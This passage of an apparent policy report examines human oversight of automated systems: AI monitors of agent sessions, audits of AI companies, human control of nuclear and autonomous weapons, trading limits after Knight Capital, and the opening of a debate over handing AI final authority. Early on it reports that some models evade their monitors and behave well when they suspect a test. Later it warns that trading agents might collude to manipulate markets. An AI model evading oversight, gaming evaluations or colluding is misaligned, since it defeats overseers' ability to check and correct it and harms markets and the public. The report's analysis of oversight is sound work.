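Companies therefore use other AI systems to decide which sessions people should read. In the same example, suppose a monitor catches eight of the ten bad sessions each day and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Reading the roughly 1,000 flagged sessions would take 21 people a full eight-hour day. That is affordable, but the two bad sessions the monitor misses each day go unread, however carefully people read the flagged ones.

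The monitor may also miss the very cases that matter. Shi and colleagues found that models' errors overlap, which suggests that the monitor may share the agents' blind spots. Developers have also found that some recent models can sometimes evade the systems that monitor them. Korbak and colleagues warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and want companies to avoid designs that would make monitoring even harder.

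An auditor can test the monitor instead of rereading the agents' work, and METR and OpenAI have run one such exercise. But such tests cover only the problems that the testers thought of, as with planted errors in a welfare agency's files.

Some models also recognise when someone is testing them, and Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that this affects their behaviour. A good result may therefore mean that the model is safe, or only that it behaves well when it suspects a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly passed emissions tests because their software detected the tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is to examine what models do in a company's ordinary internal work, which outsiders can't see without the company's permission.

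Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. If a law or company policy imposes duties once a model reaches a certain level of capability, people may not be able to tell when those duties begin.

### Stronger checks

Deeper access would address several of these problems. Evaluators could read the records of ordinary internal use, choose which employees to interview and see the messages in which staff discuss a model's faults. AI companies can fairly object that each additional outsider could leak secrets, but they needn't publish everything an evaluator sees. A regulator or a second evaluator could read the unredacted report and confirm that the evidence supports the conclusions. SB 53 already requires companies to keep for five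 years the unredacted versions of what they publish, so the state could set a similar requirement for audits.

Staff disclosures cost less than sampling and can reveal what a sample is likely to miss. An employee who has noticed a strange training run can tell an auditor where to look, which is more useful than reviewing thousands of randomly chosen sessions. For this to work, the law would have to protect staff who answer an approved auditor's questions, as well as those who report a danger to the attorney general. It would also have to let staff talk to auditors without company representatives present. Companies could still dismiss people for giving secrets to a competitor or a newspaper if they gave specific written reasons that an independent body could check.

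This protection will lose some of its value as AI does more of the work, because fewer people will have seen anything to disclose. If one agent designs an experiment, a second runs it and a third checks the result, there may be no employee who could tell METR what happened. Companies could reduce the problem by keeping some researchers who understand each major training run well enough to explain it to an outsider.

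The remaining proposal is continuous inspection. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant and moves them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the operators. A plant that dislikes a report can't end the inspections. OpenAI's assessors, by contrast, work under agreements that the company negotiated, the first of which run for weeks or months. Inspectors who were always on site would also notice gradual changes that a yearly audit could easily miss, such as a decline in how often researchers overrule an agent's plan.

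AI developers would be harder to inspect than nuclear plants. Reactors change slowly, and engineers broadly agree on what a safe one looks like, but neither is true of AI systems. The people best able to inspect AI companies can also earn far more working for them. Inspectors would also need someone to act on their findings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to shut down, whereas METR and Apollo can publish reports, and under Anthropic's draft bill the government would still have to persuade a court that catastrophe was imminent.

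## Human control of weapons

The governments that might inspect AI companies also buy from them, including for military use. Competitive pressure against limiting delegation to AI is strongest in war, because an army that requires an officer to approve every strike may lose a battle, which is more serious than a company losing customers.

### What the nuclear promise covers

President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Peru in November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese government's summary made the same point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Biden's national security adviser told reporters, in a briefing archived by the American Presidency Project, that the two countries had never made this statement before.

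The promise is not a treaty, carries no penalty, and does not commit the leaders' successors or the other seven countries with nuclear weapons. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the warning that an attack is under way, the choice of targets or the advice on how to respond. A missile can cross between continents in about half an hour, so a president may have less than ten minutes to decide. If an AI system has interpreted the satellite data and reduced the possible responses to three, the president still makes the decision, but has almost no time to find out what the system left out. This is the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe.

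In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, so a rule requiring a human to make the launch decision would not have stopped the Soviet Union from replacing him with software.

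American policy has sometimes gone further. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions, which would cover at least some warning and advice. But each administration can write a new review. In December 2024, Congress included a statement of policy in the annual defence law, which says that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The statement covers the steps after the president's decision but doesn't mention the advice before it. A stricter bill from 2023 would have banned federal spending on autonomous systems that launch nuclear weapons, or select targets for them, without meaningful human control. It lapsed when that Congress ended.

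These commitments would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but the chain of command runs on secret software and procedures. Neither country would let a rival study these, because anyone who knew how launch orders travel could try to block them. An update could also change the software the day after an inspection.

The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is still fairly believable, because few presidents would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them. That motive is much less likely to stop them from relying on AI for advice and warnings of attack, since doing so doesn't appear to give up any authority.

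### "Appropriate" judgement and "meaningful" control

For other weapons, the main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. It doesn't ban such weapons or require a human in the loop, but it requires realistic testing, a legal review and, for many of them, approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or get further instructions.

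American officials argue that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that a system defending against incoming drones may need less human input at the time of use than a loitering munition (a weapon that circles while it searches for a target) used over a crowded city. The officials add that the law of war already requires human judgement where it matters most, and that fixed rules would put the United States at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them.

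Many other governments want a standard of "meaningful human control". A commander might send a loitering munition over a valley for two hours to attack any enemy radar it finds. The commander uses judgement before the launch, in choosing the place, the time and the kind of target, and the American phrase may require no more than that. Control has to last until the attack ends, so whether anyone has meaningful control depends on what happens after the launch, for example whether somebody can call the weapon back when an ambulance parks beside the radar. In March 2026, the American delegation to the UN talks refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

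Neither phrase sets a numerical threshold, so a government could accept "meaningful human control" and then decide for itself how many seconds of attention count as meaningful.

The American rule is also easier to change than a law. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Its instructions include annual reviews and a requirement that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the Pentagon to ask what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. By late September, after the deadline had passed, the government had not published a new version.

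The Pentagon is building an organisation to use these weapons. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on guidance for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Congress could write its own limits into law, and *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports a first step.

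### How the UN talks ended in 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons there since 2017. Its draft at the end of 2025, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), included the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" and a provision against making or acquiring autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, supporters of the phrase included Germany, Brazil and the United Kingdom, while Austria and Belgium would have preferred to add the word "meaningful".

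The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Three weeks later, the Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, places the changes in the last 15 hours of the talks. Tan (2026), writing for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says the diplomats deleted requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a person review targets identified by AI before a strike. Each of the two countries had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

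Some governments also tried to weaken the wording that remained. According to United Nations transcripts, Turkey said that the word "control" in the report creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control of a weapon.

In November, the treaty's members met to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaign group's count of 98 states that supported such an agreement or were open to negotiating it. But the members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal, as the Associated Press pointed out in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

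*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", although it no longer said that the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write a text, and the members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

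The Swiss chair called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had failed to start negotiations on binding rules. The lost word may matter less than it seems, because Russia and the United States could also have vetoed the result of real negotiations. Governments that want a treaty can write one elsewhere, as they did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties and probably wouldn't join this one.

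### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used software called Lavender to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army accepted its recommendations after finding that about 90 per cent of a sample were correct. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said that the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a single low-ranking militant.

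The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts examine each target independently, as its rules and international law require. The army has not published records that would settle the dispute. The 20-second figure is based on officers' recollections, whereas Cigna's 1.2-second figure came from the company's own documents.

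If the officers' account is accurate, the review was nominal. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, and an error rate of 10 per cent would put some 3,700 people on the list by mistake. The reported check could catch only a few of them, because any male civilian the software mistook for a militant would pass. At 20 minutes per name, the review would have taken about 12,300 hours, or roughly three weeks' work for a hundred officers. The army could have done this, but it would have slowed the strikes.

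Lavender would also fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons. The UN defines these as weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, and a person reportedly approved each of Lavender's targets. Even the requirement for human review that diplomats deleted in September would have allowed a review of 20 seconds. An army could therefore reduce human judgement to almost nothing without breaching such a treaty.

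The Lieber Institute's article suggests minimum review procedures and stricter requirements for the riskiest functions. A daily limit on how many targets one officer may approve would be the easiest to check. But only the army has the records of its strikes, so checking the limit would require military investigators or a parliamentary committee with the right to read them.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

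Anthropic, an AI company, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In negotiations in 2026, it asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. It argued that Anthropic's restrictions were unnecessary because laws or military policies already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*.

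After the talks failed, Trump and Hegseth declared the company a threat to the military's supply chain on 27 February 2026, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026). The government had typically reserved that label for companies linked to adversaries such as China. Trump also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI's agreement referred to existing policies on human control.

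Anthropic sued in March, filing in two courts because the government had relied on two separate legal powers. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the wider ban. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington declined to pause the Pentagon's designation, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. As a result, Anthropic could work for other agencies but not for the Pentagon, and defence contractors could use Claude only in work outside their Pentagon contracts, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

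The two sides argued the Washington case in May. The government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that doesn't trust a supplier can simply stop buying from it. Two of the three judges seemed to doubt that they could overrule the defence secretary on such a question (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

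In late August, Judge Lin ruled that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was unlawful. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) adds that she found no basis in the Constitution or the statute for penalizing the company mainly for criticizing the government.

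On 25 September, the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that building Claude further into military systems posed a security risk that the law covers, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal. The ruling left the Pentagon free to exclude Anthropic, although the company had won on the other legal ground.

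### Can a supplier limit a state?

Anthropic's terms didn't stop the Pentagon from buying AI for the uses the company had refused, because other suppliers were willing to sell. A supplier's refusal can work only if its product is much better than any alternative or if its competitors refuse too. Trump's June memorandum makes both conditions less likely. It directs agencies to use a range of suppliers and open-source models, and to develop their own systems where commercial ones fall short. As Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, it also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use, and to write contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling important systems without federal approval.

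Even if a government accepts a supplier's terms, the supplier may be unable to enforce them. It can't easily find out how an army uses its model on a classified network, and it would have to sue a customer that can keep the evidence secret.

OpenAI's approach of referring to existing policy has a different weakness, which is that if a contract follows current policy, the Pentagon can change the limit by changing the policy. The Pentagon in effect told Anthropic that its own rules made contractual restrictions unnecessary. Within months, the president had ordered the department to rewrite its main rule on autonomous weapons. The new version may be just as strict, but a supplier that relied on the old one has no say in it.

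The government also has a serious argument. An army can't plan an operation around software that a company might withdraw partway through. Voters can't remove the chief executive of an AI company, as they can a president who misuses weapons. If private companies decided which wars their models could be used in, they would gain power over the state that people worried about gradual disempowerment have little reason to welcome.

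Yet the uses Anthropic refused are also the ones that would most reduce a government's dependence on people. Autonomous weapons replace soldiers, and automated surveillance replaces the officials and informers who watch the population. The staff of AI companies may be among the few people left who can refuse. Their refusal is a poor substitute for that of many thousands of soldiers, because a government can change suppliers in a few weeks. Anthropic's refusal did, however, make a secret negotiation public and lead a judge to examine the government's reasons. It would be better for Congress to write both restrictions into law, so that they apply to every supplier and to models the Pentagon builds itself.

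### If an adversary delegates first

The main argument against any such law is that an enemy might ignore it. If one side's drones choose their own targets and the other side's must wait for an officer, the first side can attack more targets at once and react sooner. Its drones can also keep attacking when jamming cuts their radio link, which drones that need an officer's permission cannot do. The law would then help whichever side cared least about human control to win.

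Anthropic's Dario Amodei partly agrees. In a CBS interview in February 2026, the month of the dispute, he argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their adversaries deploy them first (recalled in Mills (2026), *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*). This doesn't contradict Anthropic's refusal, since the company had objected that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. But it means the company's limit could disappear once models improve or an adversary deploys autonomous weapons.

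The condition that an adversary delegates first is also a weaker limit than it sounds. A drone that needs human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the need for approval overnight. Each government can therefore suspect that the other has already delegated, and treat its own delegation as a response. The landmine treaty suggests that fear of an adversary can undo even a firm ban. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined it.

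The best reply is that both sides lose from a war that neither intended. For a government that cares only about its own country, delegating a decision is worthwhile only if *g*, the military advantage it gains, is greater than *p* × *L*, where *p* is the added chance of an accidental war and *L* is the loss from that war. If the loss from an accidental nuclear war would be 100,000 times the advantage, delegation is a mistake if it adds more than a one in 100,000 chance of such a war. This is true even if the other side has already delegated, unless that greatly increases the advantage of speed.

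The need for speed probably doesn't justify letting machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A country with missile submarines can retaliate even after a surprise attack, so it gains little by letting a machine respond in seconds. This argument is weaker for a country whose few missiles an enemy could destroy on the ground, because delay might leave it with nothing to launch.

Rivals that share an interest in avoiding accidents can also agree to limit conventional weapons in a confrontation short of war. Two autonomous patrol boats could exchange fire before their commanders had time to contact each other. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a slower version of this danger when their warships harassed each other, and in 1972 they agreed on rules for encounters at sea. Each navy could see whether the other kept its distance. Rules on how autonomous ships and aircraft behave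 near a rival's forces would be similarly easy to check, unlike rules on who approves their actions.

The reply fails once a war has started, because neither side can still avoid the war and each may gain a good deal from faster weapons. Commanders still have some reason for caution, since they don't want to hit their own troops. Gallego asks in his letter how the Pentagon will stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths. That risk is a good reason to test the weapons thoroughly and restrict where they operate, but an army could do both and still remove the officer who approves each attack.

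It also fails where the harm falls mainly on people who can't retaliate. Israel wasn't racing against a Hamas targeting system, and a mistaken name on Lavender's reported list carried little risk of a wider war. Israel could have required longer reviews without losing an AI race, but it would have had to accept fewer strikes.

If software came to identify militants more reliably than officers do, an army could argue that human review leads to more civilian deaths, much as an insurer or welfare agency could argue that its reviewers add errors. Greater accuracy would not remove the danger of accidental war, because two accurate systems can still escalate a clash by responding to each other exactly as designed.

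Rival governments have little reason to protect each other's citizens from those citizens' own armies. So a limit that stops a government from using autonomous weapons against a crowd at home would have to come from the country's own laws, passed while its legislature and courts can still make the army obey them.

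## Automatic limits in financial markets

A broker's computers can send thousands of orders a second, too many for a person to approve each one, so regulators rely on preset limits that software enforces automatically. Markets have used such limits for years. One broker lost more than $460 million because it had not connected its limits to its trading software.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes because of a faulty software update. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled the case, describes what went wrong. (Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.)

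Knight was updating its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. The 2012 update reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending small orders for each customer order and kept sending them after the customer's order was complete. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. Knight ended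 up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and owed about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning.

Staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began at 9.30, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. But their monitoring tool raised no alarms, didn't display the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which program was responsible. While the router kept trading, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

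The people watching were skilled and attentive and had their company's money at stake, but they couldn't keep up as Knight built up unwanted positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent orders. If it had, the software would have reached the limit in about a second.

### Who operates the limits

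American and European rules place controls at several points between a trading program and the market. The table's figures for price bands and market-wide halts are American.

| Control | Who operates it | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | The broker | An order is too large, too far from the market price, or would exceed a credit or capital limit | Software rejects the order |
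| Cancel-all function | The trading firm | The firm decides that something is wrong | The firm withdraws every order that hasn't yet traded |
| Price bands | The exchanges | A large company's share moves 5 per cent from its average over the past five minutes (10 per cent or more for many other shares) | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds |
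| Market-wide halt | The exchanges | The S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent from the previous day's close | Trading stops for 15 minutes at 7 or 13 per cent (unless it is late in the day), and until the next day at 20 per cent |

The US market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker's limits to be under its "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund that trades through the broker can't loosen them to suit its own program. The rule requires "appropriate" thresholds but doesn't specify figures. The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

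The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to set limits on an algorithm's orders, positions and markets before the algorithm first runs. If the algorithm repeats a trade more than a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. A firm may override a blocked order only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after risk staff have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. This reverses the usual human-in-the-loop arrangement, because the software can stop by itself but needs a person's permission to continue. People therefore make few decisions, and each one concerns an order that already looks suspicious.

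The cancel-all function, or "kill functionality", is a weaker protection if someone has to decide to use it. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, considers it essential for cases where an algorithm misbehaves. But it only withdraws orders that haven't traded, so Knight would still have owned the unwanted shares. EU rules require monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds. At Knight's average pace, a firm would make over 7,000 trades in that time, then lose another $10 million for each minute its staff spent deciding.

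Exchanges also have duties under the EU rules. These include limiting how many orders each member may send per second and being able to suspend a member, according to the blog post *surveilling for disorderly trading* (2018).

Suppose a customer's program is meant to buy 2,000 shares at $50, for $100,000, but a bug multiplies the order by a thousand. If the broker caps orders at $5 million, its software rejects the $100 million order before it reaches the exchange.

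Now suppose the bug doesn't change the order's size but sends the order repeatedly, as Knight's router did. Every order passes the size check. A check for duplicates might stop the second one, and the European rule on repeated trades would disable the program after, say, fifty. If both failed, a capital limit of $20 million would stop it after 200 orders, which would take well under a second at Knight's speed.

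If the broker had set its capital limit at $2 billion by mistake, the orders would reach the exchange and drive up the price. The price band would stop the rise at $52.50, 5 per cent above the recent average, and trading in the share would pause 15 seconds later. The broker's staff would then have five minutes to find the fault and cancel the remaining orders. The market-wide halt would not take effect, because it responds only to a fall in the whole index.

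The present price bands, which American exchanges introduced in 2013, would have stopped only some of Knight's trades. The SEC found that Knight contributed to price moves of more than 5 per cent in 75 of the 154 shares. Most of the others probably moved too little to reach a band, and a price that drifts slowly over 45 minutes may not reach one either. The broker's own limits therefore have to stop many such trades.

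Those limits are also the hardest for outsiders to check. The market access rule had applied to Knight for about a year. Knight's compliance staff had listed its existing controls and concluded they were enough, without asking what would happen if the router failed. In October 2011, test data left in another system had cost the firm nearly $7.5 million, and Knight fixed that system without looking for similar weaknesses elsewhere. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, rather than that it complied.

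Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. It suffered much more in the market, where its shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and a rival that helped rescue it later merged with it, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Like brokers, New York's employers decide for themselves how far a rule applies to them, but a broker with careless limits can lose its business.

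### How well trading halts work

An automatic halt helped stop the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused trading in the main share-index future for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. Few people could have done anything useful in five seconds, so the pause probably helped by giving other computers time to send orders.

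The market-wide halt stopped American trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, each time after the S&P 500 had fallen 7 per cent. The index never reached the next threshold, 13 per cent, although it closed 12 per cent down on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market. That may be right, but the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without a halt.

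Halts may also speed up the selling they are supposed to interrupt. An investor who expects trading to stop when the market is down 7 per cent has a good reason to sell at 6 per cent, while it's still possible. Economists call this the magnet effect. The usual example is China in January 2016, when new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January the market fell 5 per cent within a quarter of an hour of opening. When trading resumed, the market took about two minutes to reach the 7 per cent limit. The regulator suspended the rules that night, after they had been in force for four trading days.

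Chinese investors were also worried about the currency, so prices might have fallen as fast even if no halt had been approaching. But the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to hurry to do so before the second. The American thresholds are six and seven points apart, which leaves more room for buyers to return.

Pausing trading in one share can make sense for that share but make funds that hold it harder to price. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single share. A fund's value is hard to work out while some of the shares it holds aren't trading.

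The evidence for trading halts is decent but not conclusive. They seem most useful against errors and brief panics, because a few minutes is enough to find a bug or attract buyers. If investors are selling because companies are worth less, a halt only delays the fall in prices.

### What a welfare agency could copy

Preset limits suit financial markets unusually well because markets have three features that a welfare agency may lack entirely. Prices and positions are numbers that software can check almost instantly. Orders pass through an exchange, which can refuse them even if the trader's own controls have failed. Trading can also stop for a quarter of an hour without doing most people much harm.

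A welfare agency can count its decisions and add up the money, but it can't directly measure how many decisions are wrong. A limit on the size of each debt would have done little to prevent the false debts in Australia's Robodebt scheme, because false debts of a few thousand dollars looked just like real ones.

A limit on the number of cases would have worked better. The automated scheme sent as many letters in a week as the number of cases officers had once investigated in a year. If the software had needed new approval to exceed twice the old rate, it would have stopped within days. But ministers would presumably have given that approval, because the government wanted the increase and expected it to save money. Knight's managers, by contrast, would have welcomed a limit that stopped their router. Preset limits work well against accidents an institution wants to avoid, but much less well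 against a harmful policy it has chosen.

No outside body like an exchange stands between a welfare agency and the people it pays. The same department often calculates a debt, demands it and deducts it from later benefits. A separate payments office could help by refusing to process more than a set number of new debts a month, and parliament could reserve the power to raise that number. The office would have to be independent enough to refuse a minister.

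Trading halts are the hardest market safeguard for a benefits agency to copy, because even a week's freeze on benefits could leave families without food. A halt would therefore have to prevent the software from cutting or cancelling anyone's benefits while payments continued at the last approved amount. New applicants have no approved amount, so the agency would still need staff who could decide their claims by hand.

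### AI agents that trade

Preset limits also don't restrict whether people or AI make the decisions within them. A bank could hand all its trading to AI over ten years without breaching a limit. Requiring human approval could prevent this, but in *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does "is unlikely to be realistic". She added that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

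Officials have become more worried over the past two years. In February 2025, Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve warned that AI agents told to maximise profit might converge on "coordinated market manipulation" without being told to collude (InvestmentNews). That October, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

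By March 2026 the committee expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly" (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). In November Hall warned that autonomous agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said that agents were starting to gain more discretion over trading strategies, although most uses of AI in finance still involve limited autonomy (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, 2026).

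These are mostly warnings about what could happen. In a 2026 Federal Reserve survey, 87 per cent of contacts named AI as a notable risk to the financial system. But Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists their worries as cyberattacks, complicated financing and a slowdown in AI profits, not trading agents.

Preset limits are worst at handling the danger that many firms may rely on the same few models. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Barr raised this danger again in November 2026, speaking of traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* had warned in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to hold increasingly similar positions and to act alike in a crisis.

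Limits on each firm's trading can't prevent the firms' combined trading from growing as they trade more alike. Suppose that *n* firms trade, that each firm's net buying or selling in an hour has a standard deviation of *s*, and that the correlation between any two firms is *r*. The standard deviation of their combined net trading is then *s* × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)). With 100 firms and an *s* of $10 million, this is $100 million if the firms act independently, about $507 million if the correlation is 0.25, and $1 billion if they all do the same thing. Each firm trades the same amount in all three cases, so none is any closer to its broker's limit.

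Price bands and market-wide halts respond to the combined effect, but only after prices have moved. Agents might also strengthen the magnet effect, since software can calculate exactly how far the market is from a halt, and copies of one model may all sell at the same point.

Regulators could test for herding before it reaches the market by giving many firms' agents the same simulated bad news and measuring how similarly they trade. The Bank of England has begun something like this. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank rejects a parliamentary committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and that its tests will focus on herding. Breeden says the Bank is running experiments with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. She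 also wants to explore whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives, and whether markets need a kill switch that would limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a crash.

A switch that shuts down a model shared by many firms would be harder to use than one at a single firm such as Knight Capital. The European Commission's rules require each firm to be able to shut down its algorithms without disrupting the market. One firm can usually do that because others keep trading. If fifty firms use the same faulty model, switching it off removes all of them from the market at once, perhaps when they are needed most.

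AI may also bring fast trading to markets with fewer of these protections. Adrian (2026) warned at a European Central Bank forum that circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective in private or fragmented markets. If two firms trade directly with each other, there may be no exchange to refuse the order.

Automatic limits are even harder to apply to bank deposits. Barr warned that AI agents could speed up bank runs by moving customers' money faster than banks can respond. A bank could automatically limit withdrawals, but triggering the limit would confirm customers' fears and leave some unable to pay their rent.

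## The dispute over giving AI final authority

Rules on weapons, audits and trading are all based on the assumption that people should have final authority, even if they seldom use it. In the autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry began publicly debating that assumption. Some expect humanity to give AI final authority once AI has earned it, and some think that would be right. They call this step a "handover" or "handoff", and opponents call the belief in it "handoverism".

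Final authority is the power to make decisions that nobody can overrule. Software that refuses a million loans doesn't have final authority if a legislature can ban it, but an AI system that could strike down the ban would. Both sides of the dispute are mostly thinking of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, which several companies are trying to build.

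### The case for keeping control

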